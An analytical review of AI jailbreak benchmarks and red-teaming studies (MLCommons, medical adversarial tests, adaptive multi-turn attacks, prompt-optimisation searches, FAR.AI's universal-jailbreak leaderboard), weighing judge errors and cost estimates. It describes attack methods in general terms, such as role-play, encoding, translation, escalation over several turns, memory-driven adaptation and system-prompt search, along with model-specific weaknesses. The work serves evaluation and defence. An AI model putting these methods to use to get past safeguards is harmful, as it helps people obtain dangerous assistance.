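The largest paired comparison of plain and disguised requests is version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, from October 2025. Goel and colleagues applied every attack in a standard set to each of 1,200 plain prompts from AILuminate. They took the attacks from published work but did not name them, to avoid helping attackers. The set included role-play, fictional settings and encoded text, but no attacks that a program had optimised against a particular model. Each altered prompt was a single message.

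The same judge assessed the replies from both runs. It received the original plain request with each reply, even when the prompt was disguised, so it could always check for the harm in that request. The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the safe rate from the plain run to the attacked one.

Across 39 text models, the mean share of replies that the judge rated safe fell from 79.89% for plain prompts to 60.07% for attacked ones. No model scored better under attack. The fall was similar in most of the twelve hazard categories.

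| Hazard | Safe rate, plain (%) | Safe rate, attacked (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 59.28 | 52.87 | 6.41 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.92 | 58.67 | 15.25 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 77.33 | 59.15 | 18.18 |
| Violent crimes | 75.18 | 55.85 | 19.33 |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.92 | 61.93 | 19.99 |
| Specialised advice | 84.90 | 64.58 | 20.32 |
| Privacy | 85.15 | 63.81 | 21.34 |
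| Intellectual property | 88.13 | 65.87 | 22.26 |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.26 | 59.99 | 22.27 |
| Defamation | 81.77 | 58.50 | 23.27 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.90 | 56.38 | 23.51 |
| Hate | 88.90 | 63.19 | 25.71 |

The safe rate for sexual content fell least, but it was also by far the lowest to begin with. The range of safe rates across categories narrowed from about 30 points on plain prompts to 13 on attacked ones. The attacks may have brought the models down to a similar level in every category, but the range would also have narrowed if the judge made more mistakes on replies to attacked prompts.

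MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses five grades based on one reference model's score on plain prompts. A model is "Good" if the judge flags between 7.7% and 23.1% of its replies, "Fair" up to 46.3%, and "Poor" above that. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade than on plain prompts. Twenty-nine dropped one grade and six dropped two.

The average depends heavily on which attacks the organisers included. All but one of the attacks cut at least one model's safe rate by more than 30 points. Yet under all but one, at least one model gave safe replies more often than it did on plain prompts. The benchmark counts every attack equally, so weak ones reduce the measured gap, but a real attacker could drop them and reuse the ones that worked. Goel and colleagues warn that the grades are not an assessment of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

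The choice of models also limits the result. The team started with the 100 leading open-weight models on a public ranking site, tested those that were easy to run, skipped any that didn't work, and published the results without naming the models. The average therefore doesn't describe closed models such as GPT or Claude, or finished products with filters.

A smaller trial used five models that accept pictures as well as text. The harm in each prompt was clear only when the picture and text were taken together, such as a photograph of bleach with a question about drinking it. The mean safe rate fell from 83.25% to 57.98% under attack, although one model improved. The trial used only two attacks, and one of them always worked on one model and never on another, so a different choice of five models could have produced a very different average.

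### What the judge's errors do to the gap

The judge in the text benchmark made many mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured them by applying the attacks to 921 items whose correct verdicts they knew. They report a "false non-violating rate" of 17.1%, for harmful answers judged safe, and a "false violating rate" of 29.7%, for safe answers judged harmful.

The chosen judge must have passed 17.1% of the truly harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of the truly safe ones, because the error rates of the judges that the team rejected rule out two other ways to read these percentages. One rejected judge had rates of 84.8% for passing harmful answers and 1.3% for flagging safe ones, and another had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all the items, at least 84.8% of the items would be harmful and at least 75.9% safe, which is impossible. Treating them as shares of each judge's own verdicts leads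 to a similar contradiction.

The paper doesn't use these rates to correct its scores, but the calculation is simple. If *t* is a model's true safe rate, then

measured safe rate = 0.703 × t + 0.171 × (1 − t)

A perfectly safe model (*t* = 1) would score only 70.3%. The reported average on plain prompts is higher, at 79.89%, and so are the plain-prompt averages in 11 of the 12 hazard categories. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower on plain prompts than on the attacked items the team used to measure its errors, so the judge was not equally accurate in the two halves of the comparison.

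Applying the formula only to the attacked runs corrects the measured safe rate from 60.07% to about 81%. The gap between plain and attacked runs then depends on the judge's error rates on plain prompts, which the paper doesn't give for text.

| Assumption about the judge on plain prompts | True safe rate, plain | True safe rate, attacked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made no errors | 79.9% | 80.8% | −0.9 points |
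| It passed 5.5% of harmful replies and flagged 9.0% of safe ones | 87.0% | 80.8% | 6.2 points |
| Every reply was safe, so every flag was a false alarm | 100% | 80.8% | 19.2 points |

The middle row uses the error rates that Goel and colleagues measured on unaltered prompts for the judge in their picture-and-text trial. That judge used the same underlying model with different instructions, so its rates are only a rough guide. The table shows that the published gap of 19.8 points could be almost entirely real or mostly due to judging errors.

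All 39 models scored worse under attack, but that doesn't prove they behaved less safely. If the judge raises more false alarms on replies to attacks, every model's score will fall, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. With a false-alarm rate of 29.7%, a perfectly safe model would receive only a "Fair" under attack.

But the published grades show that the false-alarm rate can't be 29.7% for every model. Three models were "Very Good" on plain prompts, and no model did better than "Good" under attack. Only one of the three fell two grades, to "Fair", so the other two must have been "Good" under attack. The judge therefore flagged at most 23.1% of those two models' replies, which puts their false-alarm rates below 29.7% even if every flag was a mistake. If the average false-alarm rate across all the models was 23%, the true safe rate under attack would be about 72%, not 81%, and every gap in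 the table would be about nine points larger.

The five models that fell from "Good" to "Poor" are better evidence of a real effect. If the average error rates apply to them, at least 31% of their replies under attack were harmful. On plain prompts, at most 28% were harmful, even assuming that the judge raised no false alarms and missed 17.1% of the harmful replies. These assumptions are extreme, so the real increase was probably larger. The benchmark is reasonable evidence that common jailbreaks made some open models less safe, but it can't establish that they lowered the average safe rate by 20 points.

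### Why version 1.0 is late

Goel and colleagues called the judge less accurate than they would accept in a final version. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons said it planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February 2026 it instead published a methods paper numbered 0.7. MLCommons (2026) stated, "This is not a Benchmark release". Its website still offered the 0.5 draft in June, and there has been no sign of version 1.0 since.

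Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain the delay in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. No one had measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack, so it could be unreliable on some kinds even if its average reliability was high. They write that such limitations "prevent the empirical results from supporting strong or stable claims" about how robust the models are. They published no new scores because a ranking based on such results could mislead people.

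The paper classifies single-message attacks by how they work and assigns each prompt to one category. The earlier version grouped attacks more loosely, which made it hard to tell whether a better score meant a safer model or an easier mix of attacks. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues want to choose attacks systematically from these categories and measure the judge's error rate in each one. With those rates and matching ones for plain prompts, readers could correct the gap between plain and altered scores for the judge's errors.

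### Medical questions that change between rounds

A study of medical AI reports a much larger fall. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, July 2026) tested 15 models, plus a sixteenth in one part of the study. In its most striking result, 94% of the exam questions that models had first answered correctly ended in a wrong answer after a program altered them. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), from MCML, the Munich research centre to which several of the researchers belong, calls high scores on fixed medical exams "an illusion".

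The questions came from MedQA, a multiple-choice set in the style of the American medical licensing exam, on which the median model scored 86%. The team tested each model on 100 questions that the model had already answered correctly. Another language model altered each question and read the new answer. If the answer was still right, it tried a different alteration, for up to five rounds in total.

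The 94% is therefore the share of questions for which at least one altered version produced a wrong answer, not the share of altered versions that did. If each version independently had a 43% chance of producing a wrong answer, five rounds would be enough to reach 94%. Most models failed within three rounds, so the true rate per version was probably higher, but the 94% isn't comparable with a score from asking each question once.

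Some of the alterations also changed the correct answer. The program could replace the right option with "None of the options are correct", or add an impossible measurement and a new option for pointing it out. It could also reverse the question, so that the model had to choose every treatment except the best one, with no credit for a partial list. Reversing the question was the most effective alteration, with an average failure rate of 60%. Doctors checked samples of the reversed questions and found 96% of them valid, so the wrong answers were mostly real mistakes. But a model that chose the best treatment and then left one inferior treatment off the reversed list failed a harder question without contradicting its first answer.

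Only two of the six alterations left the question and its options intact. One added irrelevant details, such as a relative's illness, and the other added misleading hints, such as a patient's insistence on the wrong diagnosis. These are the best test of whether wording alone can make a model answer wrongly, but the paper describes the hints as highly effective on MedQA in its results and as ineffective in its discussion. Even for these two alterations, the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the team also told the models that more than one option could be correct. That instruction alone cut the median score from 86% to 80%, and three models' scores by more than 35%.

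The second test used 192 open-ended health questions from the HealthBench set and altered each one only once. The program picked something the model had done right, such as referring a patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the question to make the model omit it. The six best models failed 76% of the time on average. This figure is closer to a failure rate for individual questions, though the program aimed every alteration at a particular weakness.

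Both tests measure whether medical advice is correct. A wrong answer can injure a patient, but a model that gives one hasn't necessarily ignored a safety rule. The study's privacy test comes closer to testing guardrails. Pan and colleagues wrote 81 requests that would break American or European privacy law if the model complied, such as requests to share more of a patient's record than necessary. The models complied 86% of the time, and the abstract presents this figure alongside the results of the attacks. But these were plain requests, so an ordinary fixed benchmark would have exposed most of the problem.

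When the team told the models to follow privacy law, the failure rate fell to 67%. The team then disguised the requests the models had resisted, for example by adding a kind motive or a token reminder about confidentiality. After several such attempts, the average failure rate reached 91%. The disguises clearly made a difference, but the 91% counts a request as a failure if any one attempt worked.

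### The same request in other languages

Goel and colleagues class translation into less widely used languages as a jailbreak technique, because many guardrails rely mainly on English data. But someone who writes to a chatbot in Swahili may be using their own language rather than disguising a request. If a guardrail works worse in Swahili, it protects ordinary Swahili speakers less, and attackers can easily get around it by translating their requests.

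*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran paired tests of whether safeguards hold across languages and types of harm. They also compared a language-model judge with human reviewers.

The human reviewers matter because a change of language can affect the judge as well as the model. A judge that reads a language poorly may miss harmful replies in it and make the guardrail look stronger than it is. The institutes recommend checking the judge by varying the model used as the judge and the wording and language of its instructions. MLCommons had a similar problem with its disguised prompts, but the institutes included human verdicts in the test itself.

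A later exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), extended the work to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The organisers used human and machine translators to put English test sets into eight other languages, then had native speakers check the results. The check helps keep the original and translated requests comparable, since a mistranslated request might be less harmful than the original. The organisers also used two language-model judges instead of one and had people review the verdicts.

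The MLCommons benchmarks can't yet provide a comparison like this. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons tests plain prompts in English, French and Chinese, but jailbreaks only in English. It also plans to treat each language as a separate benchmark with its own grades, so a model graded "Good" in French and "Fair" in English may not be safer in French.

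### Does politeness matter?

To find out whether a courteous tone affects safety scores, researchers would need to make the same harmful request courteously, neutrally and rudely, and change nothing else. Most experiments on tone have instead measured how accurately models answer harmless questions.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference equal to two of the 50 questions.

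Other experiments don't show a consistent advantage for either tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) asked three models neutral, very polite and very rude versions of the same questions, ten times each. Another paper titled *Mind Your Tone* (2026) reviews these results and reports that rudeness generally lowered accuracy, but that the effect was statistically significant only in some humanities subjects and for two of the models. In that paper's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with rude prompts than polite ones, and worst with neutral ones, though the differences were small.

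Pan and colleagues tested for bias by rewriting what a patient said, including in extremely polite and extremely rude styles, and checking whether the model's medical recommendation changed. They asked each version five times and took the majority answer. Recommendations changed in 23.9% of cases. But that figure also covers slang, dialect, limited English, Chinese and Spanish, and a program chose whichever style seemed most likely to change the answer, so the effect of politeness or rudeness can't be separated from the rest.

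The closest experiment on harmful requests is *Say It Differently* (2025), which treats style as a kind of jailbreak. It rewrote prompts from three public sets in eleven styles, including polite, fearful and compassionate ones, to test whether models would comply more often. A frightened or compassionate request may also suggest a reason to help, which a simple "please" does not, so the overall effect of the styles can't be attributed to politeness.

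No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of politeness in harmful requests. Politeness is therefore not part of the case against fixed benchmarks, which rests on their use of plain requests.

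## Attackers who adapt to the model's replies

A benchmark that replaces plain requests with known jailbreaks, as MLCommons did, still uses a fixed set of prompts. Developers can train a model to refuse those jailbreaks without protecting it against slightly different ones. The test also stops at the first refusal, whereas a real attacker would try again.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) reported that experienced red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests over multi-turn conversations. The same defences had single-digit failure rates against automated, single-message attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

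These attackers also had more attempts, time or information than the original tests allowed. An experiment has to hold those advantages constant to measure the effect of adaptation alone.

### From the first round to the fifteenth

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another. In one, the defending model reviews papers for a conference, and the attacker writes an author's rebuttal that tries to get a rejected paper accepted. In another, the defender is a coding assistant that has seen a previous user's password. A program checks each reply for a specific failure, such as revealing the password or accepting the paper. Most scenarios involve indirect prompt injection or leaked data, not users who want help with a crime.

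Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in all nine pairings. Each pairing had five battles per scenario, for a total of 945 battles of up to 15 rounds each. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the checking program. The defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones, as if the attacker had opened a new chat.

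| Attack success within | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 rounds | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 rounds | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 rounds | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 rounds | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Every row covers the same battles with a different cut-off. Jain and colleagues reported a 15-round range of 8.3% to 19.0% in an abstract at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, slightly above the 7.9% to 16.8% in the later full paper. The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

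The rise is more reliable than the ranking of the models. When Jain and colleagues applied a broader check that also searched refusals and quotations for forbidden text, they counted 152 successful attacks instead of 108. Claude Opus, which had a lower failure rate than GPT-5.4 under the original check, now had a higher one (15.2% against 10.8%).

The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. In a bigger rerun, attackers got the previous user's password from Claude Opus in 30 of 60 battles and from Gemini in only three. But Gemini accepted the rejected paper in 26 of 60 battles, and Claude Opus never did. A company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably pick a different model from one choosing a document reviewer.

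### Adaptation or just more attempts

Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of battles overall. If they had learned nothing between attempts, 15 independent attempts at the first-round success rate of 0.3% would have succeeded in about 5% of battles, less than half the actual rate. The first-round rate is based on only three successes, so the 5% estimate is rough.

Jain and colleagues got a clearer result from a separate experiment on three scenarios, in which attackers had 15 attempts both with and without a memory of what had happened so far. Attackers with a memory won 13 of 36 battles, and those without won none. The gap is too large to be chance, but it depended heavily on the attacker. With a memory, Claude Opus won 11 of 18 battles, while GPT-5.4 won two of 18. The attackers also received the checking program's feedback, which a criminal wouldn't have, although a criminal can usually tell whether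 a reply contains what they wanted.

Attacks also succeeded less often when the defender could see the earlier rounds, in 17 of 54 battles compared with 31 of 54 when it couldn't. One scenario, about extracting action items from a meeting transcript, accounted for 12 of the 14 prevented attacks, so memory may help only with certain kinds of manipulation. The attacker's instructions in this comparison still assumed a new session every time. When the researchers rewrote them for one continuing conversation, successful attacks fell further, to 8 of 54.

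A long conversation can help the model recognize an attack, because a string of failed attempts reveals what the user is after. The attacker can hide that evidence by starting a new chat, and the developer then needs account monitoring or something similar to connect the attempts.

An adaptive test can also show that a defence works. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%, even though the attacker could adapt to the change. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, but it did nothing to protect the password.

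Spreading an attack over several turns may help even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the model's replies. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of prepared conversations, attacks succeeded more often over several turns than in a single message. The single messages used a different attack method, so the number of turns wasn't the only difference.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 proprietary models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-message attacks with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, using 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang both work for Cisco, which has a commercial interest in the subject. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model and mentions AI Defense, a product it sells.

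Each model received 2,006 single messages and an average of about 466 attacks in conversations. The single messages succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and the attacks in conversations succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time.

| Model | Single message | Conversation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
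| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

At least ten of the models did worse in conversation than on single-message tests, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better, so single-message tests do not always overstate safety. The ranking of the models also differs greatly between the two kinds of test.

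The Nova figures are more likely due to differences between Cisco's two tests, besides the number of turns, than to those models being harder to break over several turns. An attacker allowed several turns can open with the best single message and stop if it works, so a good enough attacker should never do worse with more turns.

The study runs two tests on each model, but the tests don't use the same requests. Cisco's team also deliberately included single messages with high success rates, which may have made the single-message test unusually hard for some models.

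The tests also count success differently. The conversation figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations with at least one success, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If every conversation were of average length, Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% could mean that the attacker succeeded in between about 8% and 38% of conversations. The upper figure is higher than the model's single-message rate, so the reversal might disappear if Cisco counted successful conversations.

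The same problems make the large increases hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Pro's 55-point rise may be partly due to a different mix of requests. But a harder mix alone would probably have raised most models' rates, and while some rose by more than 50 points, others fell by more than 30. So the models seem to differ in how well they resist an attacker over a conversation, though the study can't measure the difference precisely.

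The clearest comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. On the same test, scored the same way, its failure rate in conversations was 43.47% when it reasoned before answering and 88.30% when it did not. A customer who switches reasoning off to save time or money may not know that this affects safety.

An attack's success depended more on the model than on the type of attack. Across five families of conversational tactics, the average success rate over all models ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each family, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was about 80 to 90 percentage points.

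Cisco's single messages were already disguised, so these results are evidence about fixed lists of jailbreaks, not about how models handle plain requests. They show that a low failure rate on such a list can't replace a test with an adaptive attacker. Conley and Chang recommend publishing both figures and reviewing any model where the two differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models had a gap that large.

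### A search that aims at a judge's score

An attacker can adapt without holding a conversation. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three programs that developers use to improve prompts for ordinary tasks and set them to look for harmful answers. The paper appeared at a student workshop of EACL, a conference on language technology.

The programs rewrote the system prompt without changing the harmful questions. After each attempt, GPT-5.1 rated the danger of the answers from 0 to 1, and the program used the rating to select what to try next. Each search used 150 questions from JailbreakBench and another public set.

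| Model | Mean danger score before the search | After the most effective search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The figure for Qwen is an average rating, so it doesn't mean that 79% of the answers were harmful. On the judge's scale, a rating between 0.6 and 0.9 meant the answer gave practical help towards a harmful goal. Gemini's score was already high before the search began, so a fixed test would have been enough to reveal a problem with that model.

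The results apply mainly to attackers who can rewrite the system prompt. Developers who build products on a model can do this, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Qwen on their own computer, but ordinary chatbot users can't.

They also depend on GPT-5.1, which guided the search and scored the result. A program that searches for high scores will keep any answer that gets one, including answers the judge wrongly rates as dangerous. Shamsi and colleagues chose a judge from a different family than the four models to avoid bias, but the search can still exploit the judge's mistakes.

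The team read 25 randomly chosen answers and agreed with the judge's scores. Even if all 25 scores matched, the judge could be wrong on up to 11% of answers, by the same calculation as for a clean test result. The team didn't report how many of the 25 answers came from after the search, where this kind of error would be most common. They also didn't explain whether the final scores came from new questions or from the 150 that the programs had practised on.

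*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, for several attack methods, the harm people saw in the answers stayed roughly level as the search went on. However, people labelled only answers that an automated judge had already marked as harmful. The finding doesn't show that such searches fail, because a search could have greatly increased the number of harmful answers without making the marked ones any worse.

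Judging errors probably don't explain most of Qwen's increase. In the paper's example, the model refused outright before the search and gave step-by-step instructions for something illegal afterwards, and even a poor judge can usually tell those apart. The exact size of the increase is less certain. A change as small as Gemini's (0.13) could be largely due to judging errors. To find out, the team could have people or a different judge rate the answers to questions that the search didn't use.

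### Every model faces a different test

Adaptive testing makes it hard to say which model is safer, because the attacker responds to each model differently and no two face the same prompts. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for analysing multi-turn attacks, one attack method may have a higher success rate than another simply because it had a larger search budget.

Results also depend on which model attacks. In Jain and colleagues' battles, Claude Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its attacks and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%, against the same three defenders. An attacking model may also refuse to write some attacks. A developer who tests with a weak or reluctant attacker will get a reassuring result that another laboratory might not be able to repeat. Combining the results of the study's three attackers gave about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker found alone, at three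 times the cost.

Saving the successful attacks and sending them to every model would make the test the same for each model again, but much weaker. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of messages without changing them. The sequences worked 67.2% of the time on the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% on the other two. A new model could therefore look far safer against a list of old attacks than against an attacker developing new ones.

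### A shared test set made from adaptive attacks

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University, tried to keep more of the strength of adaptive attacks in a fixed list of prompts. They started with HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours and ran existing automated attacks on four small open models to produce a large pool of disguised prompts. They then tested the prompts on all four models, kept 500 that worked on as many of them as possible, and sent these unchanged to models that had played no part in the selection.

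The resource-intensive search happens only once, and every later model gets the same test. When developers have trained on the prompts or the attacks are outdated, anyone can repeat the process with newer models and attacks.

| Test set | Mean attack success rate | Pairs of models it could tell apart | Harmful behaviours covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests, unaltered | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
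| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that beat the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each behaviour in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

The 81.8% success rate is an average over ten new models. A version with prepared conversations reached 78.1%. These prompts carried over to new models much better than the sequences in *Adaptive Adversaries*, partly because the selection step raised the success rate from 53.1% to 81.8%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

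The most effective prompts succeeded against nearly every model, so the results differed little between a fairly safe model and an unsafe one. These prompts distinguished fewer pairs of models than the plain requests did. Choosing the best prompts for each behaviour separately produced a somewhat less effective set, but it distinguished more models and covered every behaviour.

The rankings stayed fairly stable when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the set without any of the original prompts, with four of the 45 pairs of models changing order. A company could replace an old set and keep most of what it knew about which models were safer, though it couldn't directly compare success rates from the old and new sets.

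The prompts in the finished set still don't change in response to the tested model's replies. Even in the version with conversations, the earlier replies come from one of the small models that helped build the set, not from the tested model. The process also favours weaknesses that several models share and may miss those of a single model. The prompts are in English only, and the set doesn't measure over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues stress that the set can't replace red-teaming.

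In their own ranking, a hardened version of Llama 3 had the best score, failing on only 7% of the prompts. But its defence, Circuit Breakers, was one of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues got past by adapting the attack.

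## Independent tests of deployed models

Many of the experiments above used open models or models without the filters that companies add to their finished products. In 2026 three outside organisations published tests of commercial models with at least some of those filters in place. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, searched for jailbreaks that an attacker could reuse on many requests. Gray Swan, a security company, pays members of the public to attack models. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, launched an index that also marks models down for refusing harmless requests.

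### FAR.AI's search for reusable jailbreaks

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026, using the paid connections that business customers use. The team prepared 360 requests for help, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half make the harmful purpose obvious. The rest are technical requests that state no purpose, which FAR.AI chose because the answers have little lawful use. Two outside experts rated each technical request, and they agreed less often in chemistry and explosives, where legitimate work overlaps more with misuse.

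FAR.AI also collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The team tried 1,000 random combinations, out of more than 100 million possible, and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. Some attacks ended with a fixed follow-up message, but none changed in response to a model's replies, so this was a very large fixed benchmark of disguised requests.

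FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 others, and if it did as well on those, on all 72 in the domain. The team called an attack universal if it got harmful help on at least three quarters of a domain's requests. For comparison, the team sent all 360 requests plainly, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave harmful help.

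| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score on plain requests, and repeating each request ten times didn't reveal a difference, but their results under attack were very different. Gemini answered at most one of the 72 plain requests in any domain, but a universal jailbreak got harmful answers to at least 54 of the 72 in the domain where it worked. This is some of the clearest evidence that a nearly perfect score on plain requests can hide a serious weakness. Grok answered 15 of 360 plain requests, which gave some warning, but not enough to suggest that 385 of 500 attacks would work.

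The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than reported. FAR.AI compared its automated judges' labels with human labels on 600 replies. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that people considered safe and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. In biology they missed a third, so an attack that worked on every biology request might have scored only 67%, too low to count as universal. This error may partly explain why FAR.AI lists no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The threshold was still reachable, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. The judges also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

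Filters may also explain the biology result. FAR.AI recorded how often each company's service rejected a plain request before the model began to answer. Google's service rejected about 99% of the biology requests but none of those about cyberattacks or explosives, and Grok's service followed a similar pattern. Both models had universal jailbreaks in the domains where their services rarely blocked anything. OpenAI's service also blocked few requests about chemistry or explosives, yet no universal jailbreak turned up there, so early blocking can't be the only protection that works. Data from four companies and five domains can only suggest a link between early blocking and resistance to universal jailbreaks.

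### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI's headline measure of robustness is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search:

average cost = amount spent attacking the model / number of universal jailbreaks found

The cost was about $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first. In simplified form, the calculation is

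cost of first jailbreak ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

The cost estimate assumes an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests those that pass on 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure they work reliably. The estimate is higher when the successful attacks are close variants of one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. A first jailbreak costs an estimated $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. If the attacker ran the 103-request test on every candidate instead, the cost would be $719 to $954 for Grok and about $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

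A model's weakest domain can differ between the two measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks, Grok's cheapest domain by the average measure. The estimated cost of a first jailbreak for cyberattacks is $206, the highest of the four domains where Grok failed. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the technical paper contradicts this. It counts a jailbreak if it is universal in any one domain, and it reports none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

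FAR.AI found no working jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not calculate the cost of finding one directly. Instead, it applied the rule of three and calculated the cost as if about three of the candidates had worked. This gave $14,200, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who searched in the same way would probably have to spend more than that.

The $14,200 figure depends mainly on how much FAR.AI tested. If the team had tried twice as many candidates and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled, with no change in the models. The figure is the same for Claude, for GPT and for Grok in biology, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break. It also doesn't apply to someone with a better method than random search.

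FAR.AI bases its claim of a more than hundredfold gap on a comparison of $14,200 with the $58 average. The gap between the strongest models and Grok is at least 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the domain, when calculated from the estimates for a first jailbreak. When FAR.AI varied its other assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models didn't.

These prices exclude labour and the cost of building the software, and FAR.AI warns that they assume an attacker who already has its tools. The UK's AI Security Institute measures expert time instead. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute had still broken every system it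 tested, which is a good reason not to take FAR.AI's "none found" as proof that none exist.

### The proposed Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed rule for developers, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should install reasonable, up-to-date guardrails so that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet the standard with defences that their competitors have described publicly and already run. These include filters, as well as monitors that check a model's written reasoning before the user sees an answer. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

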